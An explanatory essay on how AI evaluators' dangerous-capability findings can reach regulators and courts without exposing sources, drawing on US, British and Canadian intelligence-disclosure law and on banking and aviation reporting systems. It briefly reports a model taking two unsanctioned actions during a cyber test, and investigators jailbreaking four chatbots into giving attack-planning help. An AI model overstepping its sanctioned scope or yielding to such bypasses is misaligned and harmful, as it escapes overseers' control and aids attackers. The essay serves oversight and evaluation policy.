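# Passing dangerous-capability findings from AI evaluators to enforcement bodies while protecting sources

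## What evaluators find, what counts as a source, and what enforcers need

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could cause severe harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or helping someone make a biological weapon. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, frames the question as what a model can enable a particular actor, or sometimes the model itself, to accomplish. Evaluators may be government institutes, private organisations or AI companies' own staff. Most can do little more than publish a worrying result or tell the company about it. The power to compel, fine, restrict or prosecute belongs to enforcement bodies, meaning regulators, prosecutors and ministries. An enforcement body that acts on an evaluator's result usually has to show its grounds, and doing so can leave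 the evaluator without the means to get further results.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government, published a result of this kind on 1 December 2026. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the network's research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

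Suppose a regulator wanted to restrict GPT-6.2 Astra because of that result. OpenAI would ask for the network's design, the instructions and the logs. If AISI withheld them, the court would have to trust the score without being able to check it. If AISI handed them over, later models could be trained on them, deliberately or accidentally, and the network would no longer be a valid test. AISI also ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, which normally requires the developer's cooperation, and a developer that has just lost a case may not cooperate again.

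A finding is what an evaluator concludes from a test, together with the records that support the conclusion. A source is anything the finding depends on that disclosure could destroy: a person, access to a model, a secret test method, or classified information. An enforcement body can treat a finding as a lead or as evidence. A lead is information good enough to start an inquiry but not used as proof. Evidence is information the accused party can see and test before a decision-maker or court. A use limit restricts what the recipient of a report may do with it, for example by banning its use to punish the reporter. It can also allow a finding to be used as a lead but not as evidence.

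The same records can become either evidence or intelligence. In *Intelligence and the Criminal Law System*, Manget (2006) recounts a meeting in the 1990s at which FBI and CIA officers argued over an imaginary apartment full of an arrested terrorist's computers and files. The FBI's general counsel settled the argument by saying that the contents were neither evidence nor intelligence yet, "just a room full of stuff".

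In November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, released a finding that is more useful as a lead than as evidence. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that investigators bypassed the safeguards of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT (often called jailbreaking) and obtained usable information for an attack from each in under 12 hours. The GAO withheld the prompts and bypass methods, and its detailed findings do not name the platforms. A regulator who reads the report has reason to question all four companies, but cannot prove from it which two products helped with an explosive device and which two with an attack on the electrical grid. OpenAI also asked the GAO to clarify where details in the plans had come from. A defence lawyer would ask the same thing, since the investigators had also drawn on outside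 sources and their own experience.

### What a finding contains

A full finding includes the task set, the model version, the state of the safeguards, the transcripts, the score, and the evaluator's judgement based on all of these. Zero Energy was one long task in which the models started on a machine with network access but no login credentials and had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research domain's administrator account, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Other evaluations consist of many questions. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes using a language model to mark the answers against rubrics that domain experts wrote, and checking the marking against human experts' scores.

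The state of the safeguards should have its own entry, because a test with safeguards off measures what the model can do, while a test with them on measures what a customer could get out of it. A company can answer a safeguards-off result by pointing to its safeguards, and an enforcement body then needs a figure like the GAO's 12 hours in reply.

Transcripts record what the model wrote and the commands it ran, and scores record how often it succeeded. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs out of 12 and GPT-6 Astra 11 out of 11, after an infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short. The dispute is over the judgement drawn from these results. AISI concluded that the two models can break into a hardened simulated network with no known attack path and no human help. But the network had no security team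 watching it, a Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models easier access to internal services than they should have had. In court, one side would quote an official of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who cautioned in Help Net Security's report that the test does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. The other would quote AISI, which called the results a floor on the models' abilities.

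To repeat the result, a second tester would need:

- the same model version, with the same safeguards off
- a copy of the network, down to the router error
- the prompt, and the software and tools around the model
- the limits on time and computing
- the scoring rule and the number of runs

*EvalCards* (2025) points out that scores can vary significantly with how the tester sets up the prompts. A second tester doesn't need the original transcripts, but an expert can read them to check whether the model really did what the score implies, which takes less work than repeating the test.

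The wording of the instructions can also determine what a finding shows. In another AISI test, GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into a simulated network. According to OpenAI, AISI had marked certain systems as out of scope and switched on live internet access, but had not told the agents explicitly how they could and could not use that access. AISI itself identified this as a possible contributing cause. An enforcer would need the exact prompt in the file to tell whether the model broke a stated rule or the rule was never spelled out.

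In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out a checklist for public reports on chemical and biological tests. It covers most of the items above, as well as the results that would rule a capability in or out and any notable disagreement over interpretation. They concede that even a highly detailed report may not allow replication, because the model, the surrounding software or the test itself may be private. Where details are too dangerous to publish, they recommend that the developer give them to an independent third party and publish that party's statement. This is sensible for readers who want reassurance, but in an enforcement case the defendant would want to cross-examine the third party.

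### Four kinds of source

Some findings come from people such as an employee who saw an internal test or an outside expert bound by a confidentiality agreement. If the company identifies them, it can dismiss them, sue them or stop others from hiring them, which may deter colleagues from speaking. Leaving a source's name out of the file protects them less than it would in a large industry, because a date and one technical detail may be enough to identify them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports an estimate of a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, and METR, a prominent one, has disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts AI company staff.

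Access to models counts as a source because companies mostly grant it by choice. AISI asks for a version of the model without its trained refusals, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, the means to train the model further, and regular technical talks with the developer's staff. Evaluators often get much less. NPR found that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests biology capabilities, agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra before release but received four. The voluntary standard SecureBio follows says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Companies can also refuse access altogether. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports in September that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. The Zero Energy results came out in December, so any break with OpenAI was incomplete.

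Access differs from the other sources because the company that grants it is often the company that the enforcement body wants to act against. A police informant's identity can stay secret while the case goes ahead, but an AI company that is penalized after letting in an evaluator can guess that the evaluation led to the penalty, even if it never sees the file. Keeping the grounds secret therefore does little to protect access. A limit on how the findings can be used might do more, but the enforcement body would have to give up some cases.

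If the tasks and solutions from a secret test reach the web, a developer may collect them as training data, and a later model can then score well from memory. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a forum post on how companies should run these tests, describes this risk and suggests sharing the full set privately while publishing a small, partly random sample. The company under test may also see the questions as they arrive at its servers, which is why AISI wants guarantees that developers will not log them. A leaked capability test makes models look more dangerous than they are, but a leaked safeguards test probably makes them look safer, since the company can block the listed prompts while similar ones still work.

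Evaluations can involve classified information when a government evaluator designs a test around what real attackers are trying to do. AISI says that detailed risk models often require highly sensitive information about how harm could occur and who might cause it. If a court trial reveals what the government knew, the target can often work out how it knew and cut off that source of information. Manget, a former deputy general counsel of the CIA, says an intelligence officer wants to protect the source so that it can produce new information, and to keep it off the witness stand.

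Different secrets need to be kept from different people. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts the contents of biological evaluations into three tiers. High-level methods and findings can go to the public, full threat models and detailed methods to trusted networks, and specific vulnerabilities to those responsible for dealing with them, including the developer. Much of what an enforcer would need for proof falls in the two tiers that are not public. Because the developer can properly be told about vulnerabilities in its own model, a hearing closed to the public would solve most of that problem. It would not protect a secret test set, because the developer is the party that must not see it.

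### What an enforcer must prove, and show

An enforcement body has to prove more to take more serious action. The figures and cases here are American, but the order is similar in Britain.

An agency can open an inquiry based on a lead alone, and the recipient of its demand for documents need not learn who supplied that lead. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may demand documents if the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sent such demands to Anthropic and OpenAI in October 2026, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites a report that outside organisations would receive them later. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) names an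 evaluator among the subjects of the same investigation. A private promise of confidentiality does not normally defeat a subpoena, so an evaluator's sources can be at risk as soon as an inquiry opens, even if the evaluator volunteered nothing.

An enforcer must show more to get an emergency order. Under *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), a federal court deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction considers whether the applicant is likely to win the case, whether irreparable harm is likely without the order, the balance of hardships, and the public interest. Some statutes relax this test for agencies. A judge can issue a short restraining order without hearing the other side, but must hear it soon afterward, so this secrecy may last only a couple of weeks. Ministries with national-security powers have more discretion, as in the June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic's model Claude Fable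 5.

A civil fine usually requires showing that a violation more likely than not occurred. The accused generally has a right to know the evidence and answer it, so an unexplained score is no longer useful at this stage. But many companies settle before anyone tests the evidence, and a settlement can avoid exposing the source.

A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and prosecution carries the widest duty to disclose. The defence is entitled to see much of the prosecution's case and any material the government holds that helps the accused. If a government institute ran the evaluation, that material could include failed runs and internal doubts about the scoring. Special rules on secret evidence relax this duty but do not remove it.

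A dangerous capability is not a violation by itself at any of the later steps. The enforcer also has to prove a breach, such as a false statement about safety or a failure to do something the law required. If company documents can prove the breach, the enforcer may never need to use the evaluator's finding as more than a lead.

### When disclosure is worth its cost

The choice to disclose comes down to an inequality: disclose if the gain in this case exceeds the value of the future findings lost. With the terms written out,

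(p₁ − p₀) × H > q × N × V

Here p₁ is the chance that the enforcement action succeeds with disclosure, and p₀ is the chance that it succeeds without it. H is the harm that a successful action prevents. q is the added chance that disclosure destroys the source, N is the number of further findings the source would have produced, and V is their average value, in the same units as H.

The numbers in this example are invented. If H is 100 and disclosure raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.7, the expected gain is 40. If disclosure also adds a 0.5 chance of losing a source that would have yielded 10 more findings worth 6 each, the expected loss is 30, and the enforcer should disclose. If disclosure also deters other sources and the number of findings at stake doubles, the expected loss is 60, and the enforcer should not disclose. Giving the accused a summary instead of the original records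 might raise the chance of success to 0.6 and add only a 0.1 chance of losing the source. With 10 findings at stake, the summary has an expected gain of 30 and an expected loss of 6, for a net gain of 24, compared with 10 for full disclosure.

The inequality leaves out one benefit of disclosure, the chance that the accused may show the finding to be wrong. It also does not show the conflict of interest between the enforcement body, which receives the gain on the left, and the evaluator, which bears the loss on the right along with its future users. An enforcer deciding alone will therefore tend to disclose too much, and an evaluator too little.

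Lawyers can make a rough guess at p₁ and p₀. Nobody appears to have measured q, N or V for AI evaluators, and H depends on disputed estimates of harms that have mostly not happened. The loss from exposing a test method can be partly estimated. Because an evaluator can build a new test, the loss is limited to roughly the work of replacing the old one plus whatever goes undetected in the meantime. Zero Energy took five months to build. There is also less left to learn from it about models that solve it every time, though AISI plans to run it on other companies' models. There is no comparable estimate of the loss when an employee is frightened or a company stops answering.

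## Criminal trials that rest on secret intelligence

Courts in terrorism and espionage trials have long had to weigh winning a case against losing a source. An intelligence agency collects information to warn its government of threats and wants to keep its sources for the next warning, while a prosecutor wants to convict a particular defendant. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Contacts With The Intelligence Community Regarding Criminal Investigations Or Prosecutions*, archived guidance last updated in 2002, warns the department's lawyers that intelligence officers have probably not used the methods that make evidence admissible.

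Leah West, in *The Problem of "Relevance"*, compares British and Canadian terrorism prosecutions, drawing partly on interviews she held in London in November 2017. She writes that an intelligence file can mix facts with hearsay and speculation, because the agency was following a threat rather than proving a crime. Canada also gets much of its intelligence from allies, who may share less if their reports turn up in court. One disclosure can also lead to another. A British prosecutor told West that her office tells MI5, the domestic security service, that if it releases material of a certain kind and has more of it, "we'll be coming back for it".

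Agencies therefore try to control how information is used after they share it. According to *Recommendations for Using and Protecting Intelligence Information*, guidance from the intergovernmental Global Counterterrorism Forum (GCTF), police in most countries need the agency's consent before citing its information in a search warrant application, and without it can use the information only as a lead.

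A defendant can exploit the disagreement through graymail, which forces the government to choose between disclosing a secret and dropping the charge. *Surveillance Technology and Graymail in Domestic Criminal Prosecutions* (Bell, 2018) separates insiders from outsiders. Insiders, such as intelligence officers accused of leaking, already know the secrets and can threaten to reveal them at trial. Outsiders, such as terrorism suspects caught through an intercept, ask the court to make the government disclose the secrets. An AI company fighting an evaluator's finding would be partly an insider and partly an outsider, since it knows its own model but not the evaluator's test.

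A defendant may need secret material for an honest defence, although the word "graymail" suggests blackmail. Whatever the defendant's motive, the government must choose between disclosing the material and risking the case. Nobody knows how common graymail is, because neither side gains by announcing that a secret ended a case. In 1980, supporters of a law against it estimated five to ten cases a year.

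### The Classified Information Procedures Act

Congress passed that law, the Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA), so that judges could settle disputes over secrets before the trial began. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Protecting Classified Information and the Rights of Criminal Defendants* (2016), a guide written for Congress, a case can go through these steps:

1. After prosecutors file charges, either side can ask for a conference to plan how the court will handle classified information. The judge can forbid the defence to pass it on and can limit access to lawyers with security clearances. If the government owes the defence a classified document, it can ask the judge privately for permission to black out passages or supply a summary.
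2. The defendant gives notice of any classified information he expects to reveal. If he doesn't, the judge can bar him from using it.
3. The government can ask for a hearing on that information. The hearing takes place behind closed doors if the Attorney General certifies that a public one might reveal secrets.
4. The judge rules on whether the information is relevant and admissible.
5. If the judge admits it, the government can offer a substitute: either a summary or a statement admitting the facts that the secret would tend to prove. The substitute must give the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense".
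6. The government can appeal at once instead of waiting for the verdict. If the trial has started, the appeal court hears the argument within four days and decides within four more.
7. If the government loses and still refuses, the Attorney General files an objection, and the judge must forbid the defendant to disclose the information. The judge then normally dismisses the case. If dismissal would not serve the interests of justice, the judge can drop some of the charges, decide a disputed issue against the government or strike out a witness's testimony.

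The main benefit for the government is that it learns which secrets a prosecution would expose before they are disclosed. In *United States v. Smith*, Judge Butzner describes a man awaiting trial for espionage who had given notice that he expected to disclose classified information. The court held its hearing and the government appealed before the trial.

Joseph Fernandez, a former CIA officer, faced charges over the Iran-Contra affair, in which US officials secretly sold arms to Iran and used some of the money to support rebels in Nicaragua. The prosecutor was an independent counsel from outside the Justice Department. The Attorney General objected to disclosing classified information, and the trial judge dismissed the case. The independent counsel appealed and lost. The Attorney General could therefore stop a prosecution that the independent counsel wanted to continue. An evaluator has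 no such veto over a regulator unless a law or a contract provides one.

CIPA works less well when the defendant is an insider. Lawyers for Oliver North, a White House aide involved in the same affair, wanted to use so much classified information that their description of it ran to 265 pages. As Bell recounts, the prosecution eventually dropped the most serious charges.

Several terrorism cases have tested how good a substitute must be. Zacarias Moussaoui, whom the US charged over the September 11 attacks, wanted to question prisoners whose answers might have helped to clear him or spared him the death penalty, but the government refused to produce them. CIPA did not strictly apply, but the appeal court used it as a guide and held that summaries of the prisoners' statements could be enough if they left Moussaoui in substantially the same position as questioning them would have. At Ahmed Omar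 Abu Ali's trial, the jury saw a complete document while he saw a version with passages removed. The appeal court ruled that the government cannot "hide the evidence from the defendant, but give it to the jury", so a substitute must replace the secret for both.

Courts have been more willing to let a lawyer see evidence that the client cannot. After the 1998 bombings of US embassies in East Africa, defence lawyers with security clearances read classified documents that they could not fully discuss with the defendant, and the appeal court accepted this. A company's lawyers could read a secret AI test on the same terms. But they would probably need help from the company's engineers, who must not see the test, to find its flaws.

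CIPA covers only classified information in criminal cases, which excludes most of what AI evaluators want to protect. Judges may still be able to allow substitutes for evidence outside CIPA's scope. The judge in the prosecution of Thomas Drake, a former National Security Agency employee, allowed them for unclassified material because a separate statute protected information about the agency's activities. A private evaluator could not claim a government privilege for its test set, but civil courts often limit who may see a trade secret.

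### Informers and agency files

The informer's privilege lets the US government withhold the name of someone who reported a crime to it. The Supreme Court recognised the privilege in *Roviaro v. United States* (1957) but held that it does not apply when the informer's identity would be "relevant and helpful" to the accused. The government lost that case because the informer was the only other participant in an alleged heroin deal, so his account might have helped the defence. In practice, an informer who only tipped off the police has a good chance of staying anonymous, but one who took part in the crime or was the main witness to it does not.

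An employee who tells a regulator which test report to look at resembles a tipster, but one who was the only person to see a manager change the results is a witness, and a court would probably want that employee's name. The informer's privilege protects people who report to officers responsible for enforcing the law, so it may not protect an employee who confides in a private evaluator.

Bell traces how courts extended the informer's privilege to police techniques. They used it to protect the location of a hidden observation post in *United States v. Green* and of hidden microphones in *United States v. Van Horn*. He thinks *Green* misread *Roviaro*, which was about protecting the informer from revenge rather than keeping him useful to the police. This matters for evaluators because the only reason to keep a test method secret is to keep it useful in future.

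The defence may also be entitled to material that the prosecutor has never seen. Since *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors have had to disclose evidence that favours the accused, and they must look for it in the files of every agency on the "prosecution team". An agency that only passes on tips from its own independent work is normally not part of the team. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, it probably becomes part of the team once its information supports a search or arrest warrant or an indictment. Even if an agency is not part of the team, prosecutors must search its files when they have a reliable indication, rather than just a defendant's speculation, that it holds important evidence for the defence.

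A government evaluator that reported a worrying score and did nothing more would count as a tipster under this rule. If it reran the test at the prosecutor's request, or if its score appeared in a warrant application, the prosecutor would probably have to search its files too. The evaluator therefore needs to know early whether the prosecutor intends to use its finding as a lead or as evidence.

The department also recommends that in some cases prosecutors ask for a search of intelligence files before filing charges. They can then draft the charges so that any secrets in those files are less relevant to the case.

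### Britain and Canada

British prosecutors also choose charges to protect sources. One told West about a case in which there was enough evidence to charge someone with preparing a terrorist attack, but that charge might have exposed a human source. Her office would instead charge a lesser offence, such as encouraging terrorism. This protects the source, but the defendant may get a much lighter sentence.

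Britain's disclosure rules make this strategy possible. Under the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996, prosecutors must disclose unused material that might reasonably weaken their case or help the defence. They need not disclose material that is neutral or hurts the accused, even if it is relevant. In Canada, the Supreme Court's 1991 decision in *R v Stinchcombe* requires prosecutors to hand over everything they hold unless it is clearly irrelevant or privileged, so a lesser charge does much less to protect a source there.

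When sensitive material meets the British test, prosecutors first try to edit it, summarise it or admit the fact it would prove. If that fails, they can claim public interest immunity, which means asking the judge for permission to withhold it. MI5's *Evidence and Disclosure* explains that a minister, usually the Home Secretary, signs the claim for MI5 material. The trial judge alone decides whether to grant it, and keeps the decision under review during the trial. If the judge rules against the claim, prosecutors must disclose the material or drop the case. The European Court of Human Rights has also said that the withheld material may not form part of the prosecution's case.

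British prosecutors see these claims as a sign of bad planning. The head of the counter-terrorism division, who had prosecuted such cases since 2006, could recall at most two that required a claim.

In Canada, a Federal Court judge, rather than the trial judge, decides whether secret material should be disclosed. The Federal Court judge considers whether the material is relevant, whether its release would harm national security, defence or international relations, and whether the public interest favours disclosure despite that harm. The trial judge, who has not seen what the government withheld, then has to decide whether the trial can be fair. A public inquiry warned that a trial judge in this position might stop a trial unnecessarily out of caution. The Federal Court proceedings can also take months or years.

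That inquiry examined the 1985 bombing of an Air India flight, Canada's deadliest terrorist attack. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) had promised confidentiality to sources who later had to testify in public. A police error revealed the name of one source, who had to enter witness protection. Another potential witness was murdered. The judge did not believe key prosecution witnesses and acquitted two defendants in 2005.

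In Canada, CSIS and the federal police now run separate investigations of the same suspects to keep CSIS's files out of the prosecution's files. CSIS can send the police a "disclosure letter", which gives them a lead they are not allowed to use to support a warrant. It can also send an "advisory letter", which they may use in court under stated conditions. Canadians call the difficulty of using intelligence in criminal trials the "intelligence to evidence" problem. In Britain, MI5 and the police investigate terrorism together, and MI5 collects information with a trial in mind.

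According to a count cited by West, Canada charged 45 people with terrorism offences between 2001 and 2014, while Britain charged 721. Britain has a little under twice Canada's population, so it charged roughly nine times as many people per head. By November 2017, Canada had charged only two of about 60 people who had returned after suspected extremist activity abroad.

The disclosure rules probably explain some of this gap, but West accepts that Britain faced a greater threat, and no figure shows how much each cause contributed. Her evidence about the rules comes largely from British prosecutors who were proud of their system, and she could not interview the police in person. She does not go as far as recommending the British system for Canada, partly because it requires the accused to reveal their defence in advance, which might be unconstitutional there. She proposes defining relevance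 more clearly and letting the trial judge decide on secrecy in terrorism cases.

A former British liaison officer told the Canadian Senate that the 1996 law improved relations between MI5 and the police because each knew what would happen to shared information. CSIS lacks that certainty, so it shares less. An evaluator is in the same position if it has to decide whether to report a finding before it knows what the regulator would have to disclose.

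### *United States v. Michaud*

Playpen was a website for child sexual abuse images that users reached through Tor, a network that hides their internet addresses. The FBI seized its server, kept the site running for about two weeks in early 2015 and used it to plant software on visitors' computers. The software sent each computer's real address to the FBI. Bell reports that the investigation had led to 350 arrests in the United States by May 2017.

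Lawyers for one defendant, a schoolteacher named Jay Michaud, asked for the software's source code to find out what it had taken from his computer, whether it had changed anything, and whether the FBI had described it accurately in its warrant application. Judge Robert Bryan agreed that they needed the code. The government still refused to disclose it, even after the defence offered to have a lawyer with a security clearance read it in a secure government building and the judge offered to examine it alone.

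Judge Bryan concluded that Michaud had a right to see the code and that the government had a right to withhold it. He excluded everything the FBI had obtained through the software, which was the prosecution's whole case. After an unsuccessful appeal, prosecutors asked the court in March 2017 to dismiss the charges in a way that would let them charge Michaud again if they could later release the code. "Disclosure is not currently an option," they wrote, in a filing quoted in ITPro's *The cyber secrets that are too good to reveal*.

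David Tippens's case involved the same software, judge and defence lawyer, but the FBI had by then classified the code, so CIPA applied. After a closed hearing without the defence, Judge Bryan decided that the code was not relevant and helpful to Tippens. The two sides later agreed on a substitute for the code, in which the government admitted that its software had exploited a flaw, and that such an exploit could change a computer's security settings and let someone else run commands on it. Tippens could then argue that a stranger might have put the images on his computer.

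The prosecution replied with forensic evidence that nobody else had broken in. Tippens's lawyers then produced leaked CIA documents about hacking a computer without leaving a trace. Because the documents were still classified, Judge Bryan barred them and dismissed two of the three charges. One possession charge remained when Bell wrote.

Bell concludes that CIPA works, and that Congress should create similar procedures for police methods that are sensitive but unclassified. The comparison gives him some support, because one prosecution collapsed and the other partly survived. But the public does not know what the judge heard in the closed hearing, so it is hard to tell whether CIPA made the result fairer or only better for the government. The FBI was also able to classify its tool after the tool caused trouble in court, which a private evaluator cannot do.

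Like the FBI's code, a secret AI test can lose its value when it is disclosed. The browser's maker would have fixed the flaw that the code relied on, and an AI developer that sees a secret test can train its next model on it. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, gave ITPro a closer example. When he worked on fraudulent clicks on adverts, he could often detect a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, because its behaviour failed one of many tests of randomness. He kept quiet about this because the operators could have corrected the fault.

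If OpenAI contested AISI's Zero Energy result in court, substitutes could answer some of its questions. AISI has already disclosed known weaknesses such as the router error, whereas Tippens's lawyers had to negotiate for similar admissions. But OpenAI might argue that the network contained an easy way in that AISI had missed. To settle that, an independent expert would have to examine the network itself, because a summary written by AISI would include only what AISI had noticed.

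Delaying a case might also help. Prosecutors in Michaud's case kept the option of bringing new charges once the code was no longer worth protecting, and an evaluator could release a test once it had built a better one. Delay would suit a fine for past conduct but would be useless for an emergency order against a model already on sale.

### Parallel construction

Investigators can also keep a secret source out of court through parallel construction, in which they use what the source revealed to find other evidence and build the case on that. For example, if an intercept reveals that a truck is carrying drugs, police might follow it until the driver breaks a traffic rule, stop it and find the drugs with a sniffer dog. Their report would begin with the traffic stop. The practice became widely known in 2013, when Reuters reported that a unit of the US Drug Enforcement Administration was passing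 on such tips and telling agents to leave its role out of their reports and testimony.

Investigators can use intelligence as a lead without giving a false account of how the case began. According to the GCTF, most civil-law countries keep intelligence out of the case file and let police use it only to look for other evidence. Police commonly use banks' confidential reports on customers in this way. US prosecutors may sometimes ask intelligence agencies for such leads.

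West gives the British example of an MI5 informer who says that a man will bomb a London Underground station on a particular morning. Police go there, find him with explosives and arrest him. At trial the prosecution says that the police had reason to believe he was planning an attack, but doesn't say what the reason was. The defence learns about the informer only if the prosecutor decides that the information could help the accused, or if a judge decides this after the defence asks for a ruling.

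The defence cannot challenge intelligence it does not know about. An arrest over explosives looks very different if an informer supplied them. If the first tip came from an illegal search, an American court might exclude the evidence that followed, but only if the defendant finds out about the search and asks. The defence therefore relies on officials to recognise what would help it, and they often fail. British inspectors reported in 2017 that 22% of the police lists of unused material they reviewed were wholly inadequate. The commission that investigates possible wrongful convictions named non-disclosure as a major cause of them.

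Prosecutors reply that the explosives prove the offence, whoever sent the police to the station, and one of them asked West, "Why does it matter?" The accused can still contest all the evidence the jury hears, and the prosecutor must check the hidden file for anything that undermines the case. This answer is reasonable when someone outside the investigation does check the file, but it fails when investigators hide the source from the prosecutor and the judge as well, which Reuters found had sometimes happened in the American drug cases.

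An AI regulator could use a finding as a lead and build its case on the company's own records without misleading anyone. But a European company facing a fine can normally see the regulator's file, which may contain the original report. The method is also weaker when the regulator has to prove that the model has the dangerous capability, because the company may never have tested for it.

The demand for records can also reveal the source. If a regulator asks for one internal test by name and date, the company will know that somebody talked, and perhaps who. A broader request hides the source better, but it takes longer to process and gives the company more reason to argue in court that the demand is too indefinite.

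## Confidential reports in banking, aviation and cybersecurity

In the criminal cases, officials had to decide how to protect a source after they had its information. Three US reporting systems set the rules in advance, so banks, pilots and companies know before they send a report what officials may do with it. Banks get secrecy and protection from lawsuits, pilots can avoid punishment for honest mistakes, and regulators face limits on how they may use the data companies share about cyberattacks.

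### Suspicious activity reports

A US bank must file a suspicious activity report when it has reason to suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves the proceeds of crime, is an attempt to evade the reporting rules, or has no apparent lawful purpose. It normally has 30 days to file after noticing the facts, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau whose database police, prosecutors and bank regulators can search.

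The bank is not allowed to tell the customer, or anyone else involved in the transaction, that it filed a report. A warning would let the customer move the money or destroy records. Officials who handle the reports are under a similar ban, and anyone who deliberately breaks it can go to prison for up to five years. In 2021 a court sentenced Natalie Edwards, a FinCEN official who had leaked reports to a journalist, to six months in prison.

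A customer who learns that a bank has reported them will have trouble suing, because federal law protects the bank from liability for making the report and for not telling the customer about it. Appeals courts disagree about whether the bank must have acted in good faith to be protected. In *Lopez v. First Union* (1997), one court held that the bank needs a good-faith suspicion. In *Lee v. Bankers Trust* (1999), another found no such requirement in the statute, so even a malicious report would be protected.

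FinCEN's rules make a suspicious activity report confidential, along with anything that would reveal whether the bank filed one, but they don't extend this protection to the underlying documents, such as account statements and deposit slips. Suppose a restaurant owner deposits $9,000 in cash at each of five branches, apparently to stay below the $10,000 threshold above which banks automatically report cash. The bank files a suspicious activity report, and a detective finds it in the database. A prosecutor then subpoenas the deposit slips and calls a bank employee to explain them in court. The jury sees the slips but never hears about the report. The owner can contest every document the prosecution uses, but he may never find out why the police looked at his account.

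Judges make the same distinction in civil cases. In *Cotton v. PrivateBancorp* (2002), a federal court ruled that the other side can demand documents a bank creates in the ordinary course of business, but not drafts of a suspicious activity report. Attaching a bank statement to a report therefore does not make the statement secret. This arrangement suits banks because they record transactions whether or not they suspect anything.

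Banks filed about 60,000 reports in 1996, when the system began. In fiscal year 2023, banks and other financial businesses filed about 4.6 million. Part of the growth came from extending the duty to report to more kinds of business, such as casinos and money transmitters. Much of the rest probably came from banks filing when in doubt, because a bank can face a large fine for failing to report and normally faces none for reporting too much.

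No official count exists of how many of these reports are used. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, surveyed 19 institutions that had filed about 640,000 reports in 2017. At the median institution, 4% of the reports led to a follow-up request from law enforcement. The institute's members would like to file fewer reports, and its figure excludes investigators who read a report without contacting the bank. In a GAO survey of six federal law enforcement agencies, published in 2020, about 72% of staff said they had used banks' reports, including the automatic ones on cash, in investigations between 2015 and 2018. Both results can be right, because an investigator can search the database every week and still open only a tiny share of several million reports. A report that looks useless when it arrives may matter years later, when its subject turns up in another case.

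The best-known failure is that reporting often changed nothing. In 2020, BuzzFeed News and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published an investigation of more than 2,100 leaked reports, covering about $2 trillion in transactions. They found that large banks kept moving money for customers they had already reported, sometimes repeatedly. A bank does not have to close an account after filing a report, and the police sometimes ask it to keep the account open so they can monitor it. But some banks seem to have assumed that filing the report was all they had to do.

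The secrecy also hurts innocent customers. A bank that closes someone's account cannot say that it filed a suspicious activity report, so the customer has no chance to correct a mistake in it.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood what their approach clearance allowed. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake about six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

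The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975 and promised not to punish most people who used it. But pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which does research on flight but has no power to punish pilots, took over the reports and began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

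A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends NASA a form with an identification strip that lists the reporter's name and contact details. NASA's analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read the report and may phone the reporter with questions. They then return the strip, which gives the reporter proof of filing and leaves NASA with no record of who wrote the report. The analysts also remove details that could identify the people involved, such as the airline's name, before adding a report to the public database. If a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA can alert the FAA without revealing who sent it. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and says it has never exposed a reporter's identity.

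FAA regulations bar the agency from using these reports, or information derived from them, in enforcement. The agency can still prove a violation with other evidence. Suppose a pilot strays into restricted airspace and a controller notices on radar. The FAA can record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if these conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a sign that the pilot is unqualified
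- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years
- the pilot can show that the report went to NASA within ten days

Pilots sometimes call the form a get-out-of-jail-free card, which exaggerates what it does, since the violation stays on the pilot's record.

The programme does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA sends reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, and reports of crimes to the FAA and the Department of Justice. Both kinds of report still carry the reporter's name, so a pilot who admits to smuggling on the form is identified to law enforcement.

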